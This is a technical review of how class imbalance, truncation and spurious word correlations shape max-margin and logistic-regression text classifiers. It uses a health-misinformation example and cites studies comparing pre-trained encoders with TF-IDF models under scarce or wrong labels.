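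A fixed penalty on the weights, as in LIBLINEAR, gives a finite solution that is generally not the max-margin one. Lyu and colleagues proved that logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero. Results about max-margin classifiers are therefore most relevant to weakly regularised models.

### The two-Gaussian model

Lyu and colleagues study the simplest setting in which both imbalance and the number of features matter. Each example belongs to the minority class with probability π and has d features, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The features have mean vector μ in the minority class and −μ in the majority class, and the length ‖μ‖ is the signal strength. The number of examples n grows with d, and the ratio δ = n/d stays fixed.

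The max-margin weight vector has length 1, so on a new example the noise adds a standard normal variable G to the score. The signal adds or subtracts ρ‖μ‖, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and μ. If training had found the direction of μ exactly, ρ would be 1. The scores of new examples are therefore normal in both classes, with means ρ‖μ‖ + b for the minority and −ρ‖μ‖ + b for the majority. The two distributions overlap, so some examples fall on the wrong side of zero.

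Training examples cannot do so, because the classifier separates them. Lyu and colleagues found the exact distribution of their scores. Multiplying each score by its label y, so that positive means correct, gives

$$\text{new: } \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + yb + G \qquad\qquad \text{training: } \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + yb + G\}$$

The training scores follow the same bell curve, except that every example that would have scored below the margin κ scores exactly κ. Lyu and colleagues call this truncation.

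The classifier moves those examples up to the margin by fitting the noise in their features, and the model limits how much of this it can do:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ \kappa-\rho\lVert\mu\rVert-yb-G\}^2\big]\ \le\ (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The left side is the average squared distance that training examples have to move. The limit on the right rises with the number of features per example and as the weights turn away from the signal. Lyu and colleagues describe this limit as an "overfitting budget" that the two classes share. Since the average runs over all examples, moving a rare class adds little to it. If 5% of posts are false, moving all of them by 2 adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the average, while moving all the true ones by 2 adds 3.8. The widest margin therefore comes with a negative intercept. With that intercept, most true posts are already beyond the margin, and a large share of the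 false ones have to move up to it. New false posts are not moved this way, and many of them score below zero.

With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the limiting error rates are

$$\text{minority: } \Phi(-\rho\lVert\mu\rVert-b) \qquad\qquad \text{majority: } \Phi(-\rho\lVert\mu\rVert+b)$$

If the signal term ρ‖μ‖ is 1.5 and the intercept is −1, the classifier misclassifies Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the minority class and Φ(−2.5), or 0.6%, of the majority. With an intercept of 0, both rates are Φ(−1.5), about 7%. Among 1,000 new posts, 50 of them false, the first classifier misses about 15 false posts and wrongly flags 6 true ones. With equal error rates, the second misses 3 and wrongly flags 63, about three times as many mistakes in total.

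### What imbalance does to the intercept and the ranking

Lyu and colleagues' main simulation used 10,000 examples, 15% of them in the minority class, with 4,000 features and a signal strength of 1.75. Truncation affected more than half of the minority's training examples and a much smaller share of the majority's. The table gives the solution of their equations for this setting and three other minority shares.

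| Minority share | Signal term | Intercept | Minority error | Majority error | Error in each class with intercept 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.31 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 15% | 1.27 | −0.60 | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.15 | −1.25 | 54% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 2% | 0.97 | −2.15 | 88% | 0.1% | 17% |

Most of the damage to the minority class comes from the intercept. In each imbalanced row, though, the intercept is within 0.2 of the value that would minimise total errors with the same weights. Moving it to zero would therefore lower accuracy, as would flagging every "miracle" post.

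The falling signal term is a separate problem because changing the intercept cannot undo it. It lowers the ROC-AUC from 0.97 with equal classes to 0.92 with a 2% minority. The bank-loan simulations of Schutte and colleagues, with at most six predictors, showed no such loss once there was enough data. Here there are 4,000 features and, in the last row, only 200 minority examples. Nearly all of these lie exactly on the margin, compared with about 13% of the majority, so the classifier has fitted the noise in almost every minority example. A classifier built from the exact μ would have a signal term of 1.75 and, with an intercept of 0, would misclassify only 4% of each class.

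The equations hold in the limit of large n and d, but Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with just 100 examples and 200 features. As the minority share approached zero, the minority error rose towards 100% and the majority error fell towards zero.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, found a similar failure in another Gaussian model, which allows several classes and far more features than examples. In their analysis, noise from majority examples comes to dominate the weights for the minority classes. They also trained nonlinear classifiers on imbalanced image datasets, and the results agreed fairly well with the theory.

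### Truncation in real data

To test the theory on text, Lyu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 768 features that BERT produced for each of 6,377 IMDb film reviews. Only 2% of the reviews, or about 127, were negative. There were eight times as many reviews as features, but the reviews were still linearly separable. The training scores had the truncated shape that the theory predicts, and the test scores were worse for negative reviews than for positive ones. Lyu and colleagues plot these distributions but give no error rates.

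The features may have been unusually well suited to the task. The appendix lists a version of BERT already fine-tuned on IMDb's training reviews, so the experiment uses none of those reviews. Sentiment is easier to predict from this version's features than from those of the original BERT, which would help explain why so few features could separate so many reviews.

Truncation also appeared in gene activity measurements and photographs. In a later talk, Lyu and colleagues added a case closer to misinformation, a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The classifier had to tell truthful answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthful answers were the minority class, and their training scores were truncated in the same way.

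### When a correction can help

Lyu and colleagues also analysed a more extreme limit where the minority share goes to zero as the signal strength and the number of examples per feature grow. The outcome then depends on r = d/(πn), the number of features per minority example. The correction they consider requires a wider margin on the minority side, which moves only the intercept.

| Features per minority example | Ordinary max-margin classifier | With suitably adjusted margins |
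|---|---|---|
| r far below ‖μ‖² | both errors go to 0 | both errors go to 0 |
| r between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴ | minority error goes to 100%, majority error to 0 | both errors go to 0 |
| r far above ‖μ‖⁴ | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

In the middle case, the weights rank new examples almost perfectly, but the intercept is so negative that the classifier never predicts the minority class. Moving the intercept corrects nearly all the errors. In the last case, the weights are mostly noise, and the average of the two classes' error rates is at least 50% wherever the boundary is.

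The simulation accompanying this theorem used 2,000 features and about 4,280 examples. At that size, the boundaries between the three cases are at roughly 205 and 21 minority examples. With more than 205, the minority class needed no correction, and with fewer than 21, no correction would help. The theorem describes how errors behave as the dimensions grow, so the changes between cases are gradual in a dataset of this size.

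The health posts, with 50,000 word features and 50 false examples, have r = 1,000. For a correction to work, ‖μ‖⁴ would have to be well above 1,000, so the signal strength ‖μ‖ would have to exceed 5.6. At that strength, a classifier built from the true μ would make about one mistake in 100 million posts, and hardly any real task allows such accuracy. With 768 features from BERT, r is about 15, and a signal strength of 2 would be near the boundary. A linear probe may therefore be correctable when a word-based classifier trained on the same 50 false posts is not. These figures are rough guides, because the theorem omits constant factors and the features of real text are far from independent.

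### Probabilities become less reliable

Lyu and colleagues measured calibration in simulations with 1,000 examples, 500 features and a signal strength of 1. Their calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of the minority class and its actual frequency among examples given that probability. The error was 0.001 when the classes were equal, 0.04 when the minority class made up 25% of examples, 0.12 at 10% and 0.18 at 5%. An error of 0.18 corresponds to a typical gap of about 42 percentage points.

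Much of this gap comes from the correction for imbalance. Lyu and colleagues had adjusted the margins so that both classes had the same error rate, which sets the intercept to zero. In their model, the correct log-odds for an example with score z are then

$$2\rho\lVert\mu\rVert z+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The classifier assigns a probability of 50% to an example with a score of zero, but the correct probability is 5% when the minority class makes up 5% of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how badly calibrated an uncorrected classifier would be. Lyu and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the corrected probabilities rises with imbalance, but their evidence on calibration error comes from simulations and plots of the IMDb data.

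Separable data cause another calibration problem, even when the classes are balanced. Lyu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, but in unpenalised logistic regression it can grow for as long as training continues. In their IMDb experiment, some scores were in the hundreds, and even a score of 100 corresponds to a probability indistinguishable from 100%. Such a classifier can assign a probability near 100% to the wrong class for a new text.

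### Where text departs from the model

The model assumes independent features with equal variance, but words from the same phrase or topic tend to occur together. For correlated features, Lyu and colleagues offer only a conjectured formula. Correlation also leaves a vocabulary of 50,000 words with fewer than 50,000 independent pieces of noise, so counting the vocabulary probably overstates how easily a classifier can overfit.

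Word counts are also far from normally distributed. The theorem about the three cases allows other distributions, provided that no feature has extreme values once its variance is scaled to 1. A word that occurs in one text out of 10,000 violates this condition, because its scaled value is about 100 in the texts that contain it. A rare word can decide the label of a text on its own, which no single feature can do in the Gaussian model when the signal is spread over thousands of features.

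Lyu and colleagues found that when the classes are not separable, unpenalised logistic regression distorts training scores more smoothly, raising low scores without lining them up at a margin. The distortion shrinks as the number of examples per feature grows. Ordinary regularisation also changes the result. A text classifier with a moderate penalty probably behaves more like the non-separable case than the max-margin limit, although their theorems do not cover moderate penalties.

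In the model, training and test examples come from the same source, so a classifier can wrongly learn only noise. On real text, a max-margin classifier can also use artefacts to widen its margin.

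## How word weights settle on spurious correlations

A word can get a large weight for reasons unrelated to what makes a claim false. The word may be more common in one class because of how people collected the data, or by chance, which happens easily when the class is small. The training objective can also favour an artefact over a feature that predicts every label correctly.

### Biased collection

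Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model biased collection as a filter. A person draws texts from a source in which a certain word occurs equally often with both labels. If the word appears in a text with label 0, the person discards the text with probability r and draws another. Among the collected texts that contain the word, the share with label 1 is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

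With r = 0.5, the share is two thirds instead of one half. Collecting more texts in the same way does not help, because the observed share just gets closer to two thirds.

If a linear classifier uses a single word and has no penalty, the effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose the health team throws away half of the true posts that mention "measles". This doubles the odds of "false" among posts with the word and raises the word's weight by ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the class prior.

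To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label and p₀ the share to expect if the word had no connection with the label. Then

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In a collection with equal classes, p₀ is 0.5. If "measles" occurs in 100 posts, 60 of them false, z is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If it occurs in 1,000 posts, 600 of them false, z is 6.3. Testing thousands of words produces many high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 1% by the number of words, which is 28,000 in their main example. A word then needs a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this if it appears with the same label 75% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%.

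Gardner and colleagues' main example is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Very many words exceeded the threshold for a link to a label, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". To test whether a fine-tuned encoder had learned these links, they gave it single words as input. For the 50 words most strongly linked to a label, the encoder's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the 50 least linked. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the encoder may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

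The health posts have unequal classes, but the test still works if p₀ is the class prior. The word "miracle", with 20 false posts out of 58, gets

$$z=\frac{0.345-0.05}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/58}}\approx 10.3$$

Suppose "measles" has the same counts because the team collected its false posts during an outbreak. It gets the same z and, in a one-word classifier, the same weight of 2.77. The test detects a correlation in the collection, but it can't distinguish a word that will still signal false posts next year from one that won't.

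### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues would count both words as spurious. They argue that in a language understanding task no single word should indicate the label, because context can always change what the word contributes. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They concede that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, but they object to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding.

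This standard leaves a linear classifier with nothing to learn from single words, because zero weights would minimise the logistic loss if every word were independent of the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a tiny example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, and no set of single-word weights can classify all four texts correctly. A classifier that also uses word pairs can, but if it has learned "very good" as a positive pair, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every feature would leave nothing to learn.

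*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) disputes that all correlations have the same status. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive reviews. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein uses a small grammar to show that at least one of the words will be correlated with the label unless very special conditions hold, one of which is that negated sentences are exactly as common as plain ones. Correlation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an artefact, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

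Negation is a harder case, because a reader needs the word "not" but cannot classify a text from it alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such words from irrelevant ones, such as a director's name in a film review. A classifier should ignore the director's name, but it should use "not" together with the words around it. A linear classifier on single words cannot do that, because it adds the same amount to the score for "not" in "vaccines do not cause autism", which is true, and in "vaccines do not prevent measles", which is false.

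The distinction also affects how to test a classifier. Swapping the director's name should leave the prediction unchanged, but swapping "not" for another word should often change it, so a tester has to vary the context around "not" instead. The new contexts can introduce difficulties of their own. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where one does not follow from the other. It labelled 94% of these pairs correctly in an ordinary dataset and 56% in a purpose-built one, which also contained unfamiliar grammar.

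A classifier in practical use needs correlations that will last. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the moon, so the link is stable enough to be useful. The word "miracle" could be a similar case if sellers of false cures keep using it.

### Coincidences in a small class

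Some correlations come from neither the subject nor the collection method. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all examples, regardless of class. The probability that it is present in all n minority examples is 2^(−n), and so is the probability that it is absent from all of them. It therefore has the same value throughout the minority class with probability

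$$2\times 2^{-n}=2^{1-n}$$

Suppose a binary feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each example. With one minority example, the feature is certain to be constant across the minority class. The probability falls to 6% with five examples and 0.2% with ten. If a dataset has 20,000 independent features of this kind, about 39 of them will be constant across ten minority examples.

Majority examples can reveal the coincidence. A feature that all ten minority examples share will still occur in about half of the majority examples, so it separates the classes poorly, and more majority examples make this clearer. This doesn't work for a feature that is rare in the majority class. Hackstein and Bender mention copyright tags on photographs, which image classifiers have picked up before.

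Their experiments use images, not text. They trained neural networks on photographs of faces, labelled by smile or by gender, and on medical tissue slides, with 100 or 200 minority images and 10 to 30 times as many majority images. They found and corrected shortcuts with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A program changes an image just enough to reverse the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then labels the changed image. If the teacher's label changes too, the classifier was using a relevant feature. If not, it was using a shortcut, such as the background, and the changed image becomes a counterexample for further training, with the teacher's label. The table gives F1 as a percentage for 100 minority images.

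| Task | Majority images per minority image | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 10 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| Smile | 30 | 74.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 |
| Gender | 10 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 88.1 |
| Gender | 30 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 87.0 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 92.0 |
| Tissue slides | 30 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

Removing shortcuts may not account for all of the gains. Hackstein and Bender used teacher networks trained on better datasets instead of human experts, so the corrected classifiers also received information missing from the small training sets.

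### Rare words

Most words occur in far fewer than half of all texts, so the calculation needs adapting. Suppose a word occurs in five of the 1,000 health posts and has no connection with the label. Each occurrence has a 5% chance of being in a false post, so the probability that all five are in true posts is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The table shows the probability of each possible split between true and false posts, and how many words to expect with that split if the vocabulary has 20,000 such words. The last column gives the total pull on the word's weight when training starts from the class prior (0.95 up for each false post, 0.05 down for each true one).

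| False posts with the word | Probability | Words out of 20,000 | Initial pull on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 15,476 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 20.4% | 4,073 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 429 | +1.75 |
| 3 or more | 0.12% | 23 | +2.75 or more |

So chance produces thousands of words that look like weak signs of a true post and about 23 that look like strong signs of a false one. Someone who checks the classifier by reading its highest-weighted words could easily mistake those 23 for real evidence that a post is false. The actual number is probably higher than 23, because posts about the same event share many words, so one coincidence adds several words at once.

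With 500 false and 500 true posts, the errors would be more symmetrical, because about 625 of the 20,000 words would occur only in false posts by chance and another 625 only in true ones. When 5% of posts are false, it is very unlikely that any of the words would occur only in false posts by chance.

The z-statistic is misleading for words as rare as these. A word with three false posts out of five gets a z of 5.6, which is above the threshold of about 5, even though the exact probability of three or more false posts by chance is 0.12%. The formula assumes a bell curve, and Gardner and colleagues note that this requires many occurrences. An exact binomial test avoids the problem. With 20,000 words and a 1% significance level, it would flag a word that appears in five posts only if all five were false.

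### A shortcut preferred to a perfect feature

One could hope that a classifier will ignore artefacts if the data contain something better. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that it may not. In their experiment, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortcut z equals the label in 90% of the training examples. The classifier receives 300 features:

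$$x=(10z,\; y,\; \delta_1,\dots,\delta_{298})$$

The second feature is the label itself, so a model with weight on that feature alone would classify every example correctly. The 298 values δ are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on those where it disagreed.

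Puli and colleagues' explanation is that logistic regression on separable data tends towards the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A shortcut that is wrong for some examples can still be part of the shortest solution if noise features can make up for its errors.

The sums are simple in a more extreme version, where only 10 of the 1,000 examples disagree with the shortcut and there are 3,000 noise features. Using only the perfect feature requires a weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. The alternative has two parts:

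- A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut gives the 990 agreeing examples a score of 2 and the 10 disagreeing ones a score of −2, at a cost of 0.04 in squared length.
- Weights on the noise features then add about 4 to each of the 10 disagreeing examples. Their noise values act almost like fingerprints, so this shifts the other scores by only about 0.23 in either direction. It costs 4² × 10/3,000, or about 0.05.

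All 1,000 examples now score about 2 on the correct side, and the squared length of the weight vector is 0.09 instead of 1. The max-margin classifier's weight vector is no longer than this one, so its weight on the perfect feature cannot exceed about 0.3. In the solution constructed here, a new example that disagrees with the shortcut has no memorised fingerprint to offset it, so the example scores about −2 and gets the wrong label.

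Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when few enough examples disagree, the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise features. Its accuracy on new disagreeing examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even with fewer features than examples, so the problem can also affect classifiers without a huge vocabulary. However, the theorem does not specify its constants, and the same construction would give no advantage in the experiment. With about 100 disagreeing examples and 298 noise features, the noise weights alone would need a squared length of about 1.3. Slow training may therefore explain part of the experiment's result.

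The factor of 10 in front of the shortcut matters because a feature with large values needs only a small weight. Repetition can have the same effect in text. If a news agency's house style consists of 100 words and phrases that always appear together, the classifier can produce the same score by giving each one a hundredth of the weight that a single feature would need. The weight vector is then a tenth as long, as it would be if one feature had values ten times as large.

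*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that max-margin classifiers favour combinations of features that vary a lot across the data. Ordinary squared regularisation has the same effect, so the problem can also arise in penalised classifiers. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links reliance on a spurious feature to the strength of regularisation, the feature's variance and its correlation with the relevant feature.

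Holstege and colleagues tried to remove the preference for high-variance features by whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, this raised a linear probe's accuracy on the worst-classified group by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a text dataset similar to SNLI where negation words are the misleading cue, it made no significant difference. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may require them.

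Puli and colleagues changed the loss to penalise scores far beyond the threshold. In their linear example, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin has to rely on the perfect feature alone if there are fewer features than examples. They tested four such losses with neural networks on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 60% to between 68% and 70%.

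Misinformation data usually has no feature that predicts the label perfectly, because the text often does not determine the label. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study the case where the relevant features are also noisy. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails. One that uses noisy relevant features has to memorise a fraction of all the examples, which can be many more. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, where the shortcut held for 90%, the error rate on the worst-classified group was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. The large models had the lower average error, so they would have looked better on an ordinary test set.

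### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start with a case in which the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. The data have only two features, one that perfectly predicts the label and a shortcut, each equal to +1 or −1, so every training example is one of four points. The widest gap between the classes lies along the axis of the perfect feature, so the classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, no matter how often the shortcut agrees with the label.

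Real data differ because the relevant information is spread over many features, and separating more examples requires larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on images of digits and objects. They suspect that a larger sample simply contains more hard cases. Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest weight length that separates all the examples without the shortcut, and ‖w_min‖ the smallest length that separates only the disagreeing ones. With few disagreeing examples, the second length is much smaller. The classifier can then use the shortcut for most of the data and small additional weights for the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Writing R for the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they prove that the weight on a shortcut with values +1 and −1 satisfies

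$$1-2\sqrt{R}\ \le\ w_{\text{shortcut}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{R}-1$$

If R is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example with a margin of 1. If R is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

A second mechanism, the statistical skew, affects even the four-point data, because gradient descent starts by following the averages. At the first step every example pulls equally hard. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, its weight moves by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for every unit that the perfect feature's weight moves. With p = 0.9 that is 0.8. Later steps correct this, but slowly. For the closely related exponential loss, the shortcut's weight settles at

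$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx 1.10$$

while the weight of the perfect feature grows only with the logarithm of training time. At time 1,000 it is about 6.4, and at time one million about 13.3. In this small example the perfect feature always outweighs the shortcut, but after the shorter run, an artefact about six times as strong in use as in training would reverse the prediction.

Copying examples changes how often they occur without changing the gap between the classes, so Nagarajan and colleagues used copies to isolate the effect of frequency. They included each image twice, once with a shortcut that agreed with its label and once with one that disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Neural networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut. Reposts could have the same effect in social media data. Software like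 LIBLINEAR trains linear classifiers to completion, but a strong penalty on the weights has a similar effect to stopping early, because it keeps the weights close to the direction of the first training step.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a similar sequence in neural networks. Once the network can classify most examples confidently by using the shortcut, those examples contribute little to further training, and the network memorises the exceptions. A text classifier trained from scratch on CivilComments in the same paper classified 91% of comments correctly overall but only 53% in the worst-classified group.

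Neural networks can sometimes learn the correct rule more often when a larger share of training examples has a shortcut that agrees with the answer. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. With two layers, no training run learned the correct rule when the shortcut agreed with the answer half the time, but 77% of runs did when it agreed 90% of the time. With one layer, the imbalance kept the network relying on the shortcut. A linear classifier on the raw numbers could not represent the correct rule, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit there.

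### Class imbalance and exceptions to an artefact

The skews above depend on the imbalance between examples that agree with the artefact and exceptions to it, so they can occur even when the classes are balanced. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the classes were equal in size, but exceptions made up only 10% of the data. Conversely, a dataset in which 5% of posts are false can have no artefact.

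The two imbalances reinforce each other when most of the exceptions are in the minority class. The table compares two artefacts in a collection of 1,000 posts, first with classes of equal size and then with 5% false posts.

| Artefact | Exceptions with 500 false posts | Exceptions with 50 false posts |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's name, in all true posts and 40% of false ones | 200 false posts | 20 false posts |
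| "Measles", in all false posts and 20% of true ones | 100 true posts | 190 true posts |

Class imbalance removes nine tenths of the exceptions for the agency's name, so the classifier can easily memorise the rest. But it nearly doubles the exceptions for "measles", which gives the classifier more evidence against relying on that word.

An experiment by Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, fits the first pattern. They trained a linear classifier on two features. One separated the classes equally well in all their datasets. The other was high in every negative training example but could be high or low in positive ones, so only positive examples broke the correlation between high values and the negative class. When Zuo and colleagues reduced the share of positives from 50% to 10%, the classifier put relatively more weight on this unreliable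 feature, and it detected negatives better but positives much worse.

Celebrity photographs combine the two imbalances in the same way. Blond hair is the rarer label, and few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can treat "man" as a sign of "not blond" with few exceptions to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on this task and gave the small groups extra weight. The smallest network had an error rate of 26% on its worst-classified group, while the largest networks had error rates above 60% on theirs. The large networks did worst on blond men.

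Adding majority examples can help at first, as Hackstein and Bender found with tissue slides. In a separate test, they took 90% of 100 minority images from one hospital, compared with 10% of the majority images. Majority images from that hospital are exceptions to the correlation between label and hospital, and their number rises from 10 to 300 as the majority class grows from 100 to 3,000 images. The minority class still has only 10 exceptions, which come from the other hospital. Average accuracy across the four combinations of label and hospital was lowest when the classes were equal in size and improved with a moderate surplus of majority images. It fell again with 30 times as many majority images, which Hackstein and Bender attribute to the effect of severe imbalance on training.

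## Linear models and pre-trained encoders on scarce, noisy and unanswerable labels

A fine-tuned encoder can also predict the majority class too often, because it ends in a linear layer with an intercept, or memorise its training texts, because it has millions of adjustable parameters. But after pre-training it already represents "jab" and "vaccine" as related, whereas a TF-IDF classifier has to learn a weight for each from labelled posts. How much this advantage helps depends on whether the labels are few, partly wrong, or impossible to predict from the text.

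### Few labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a linear model and a pre-trained encoder on the same examples. The encoder, Laya, is built on ModernBERT-large, a recent relative of BERT with about 395 million parameters. It takes a message, a question and a list of possible answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability. The linear model is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values for words, short phrases and letter sequences. A large language model wrote and labelled all the messages, 2,818 for training and 1,065 for testing.

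| Training examples | Encoder accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | Encoder's lead on identical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% | 21.1 points |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% | 8.9 points |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% | 3.8 points |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% | 0.9 points |

The lead differs slightly from the gap between the two accuracy columns because some accuracies are averages over several random subsets. With all 2,818 examples, the lead is too small to distinguish from zero.

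Much of the 21-point lead existed before the encoder was trained on the 143 examples. Laya was already trained for decisions of this kind, and it answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly without further training. The 143 examples added only about five points. An encoder without that earlier training would have had to learn the task from those examples, so its lead would probably have been smaller.

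The linear model may also have had an unusual advantage, because messages that one language model writes for the same answer tend to resemble each other, and this helps a classifier that matches words. On one of the seven tasks, routing messages in several languages, logistic regression overtook the encoder and finished at 78% against 74%. Khan and Misri suggest that this happened because the encoder was pre-trained on English.

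### Wrong labels

Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. In most runs, they picked the wrong label at random. In the others, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, which was the one that models trained on clean labels rated most plausible. For example, they would relabel a login question as a password question.

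| Wrong labels in training | Encoder accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | Encoder's loss | Logistic regression's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% | | |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% | 0.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% | 8.7 points | 19.5 points |
| 20%, fixed partner | 79.4% | 75.8% | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |

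The encoder lost about half as much accuracy as logistic regression with 20% random errors, and about three quarters as much with partner errors.

Partner errors do more damage than random ones because they give all of a topic's mislabelled messages the same wrong label. Suppose a task has twelve topics and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, 80% of login questions keep their label and each of the eleven wrong topics gets less than 2%, so the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by 44 to 1. If all the errors go to "password", the ratio is only 4 to 1. The correct label is still the most common in both cases, so a model that learned these shares exactly would lose no accuracy. But in a small sample, a few extra errors among messages with a particular phrase can easily overturn a 4-to-1 majority.

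A true-or-false task has only one possible wrong answer, so random errors behave like partner errors. The last row of results above is therefore probably the best guide to misinformation labels, and the encoder's advantage is smaller in that row.

Wrong labels do more harm when classes are imbalanced. If someone flipped 5% of the labels in the 1,000 health posts at random, about 48 true posts would be labelled "false", and about 48 of the 50 false posts would keep that label. Half of the posts labelled "false" would then be true, even though 95% of all labels would be correct. Label errors may also do more harm when there are fewer examples. In Khan and Misri's experiment, 20% random errors lowered the encoder's score by 5.6 points with 1,413 examples and by 3.4 points with 2,818.

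Each of these encoder results comes from a single training run. Chance differences between test questions would not explain the losses at 20% and 40%, but a second run could give somewhat different figures. Human annotators' mistakes also differ from the ones in this experiment, because people err more often on difficult texts. Khan and Misri point to earlier work on recognising names in text, where real annotation errors did considerably more harm than simulated ones.

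### General patterns first, errors later

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) offer an explanation for why the encoder tolerates wrong labels. They trained BERT to recognise names of people, places and organisations, using data with some deliberately wrong labels. BERT first learned patterns that many examples share. Its performance on new text then levelled off, and it memorised the wrong labels only later. Because it favoured frequent patterns, BERT also learned rare classes poorly and tended to forget them.

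It makes sense that the model fits the correct labels before the wrong ones. Correctly labelled login questions all push the weights of their shared features towards "login", while random errors push in different directions and partly cancel out. Once the model fits this shared pattern, the wrong labels dominate further training, as exceptions to a shortcut do, and the model can fit them only through details specific to each message.

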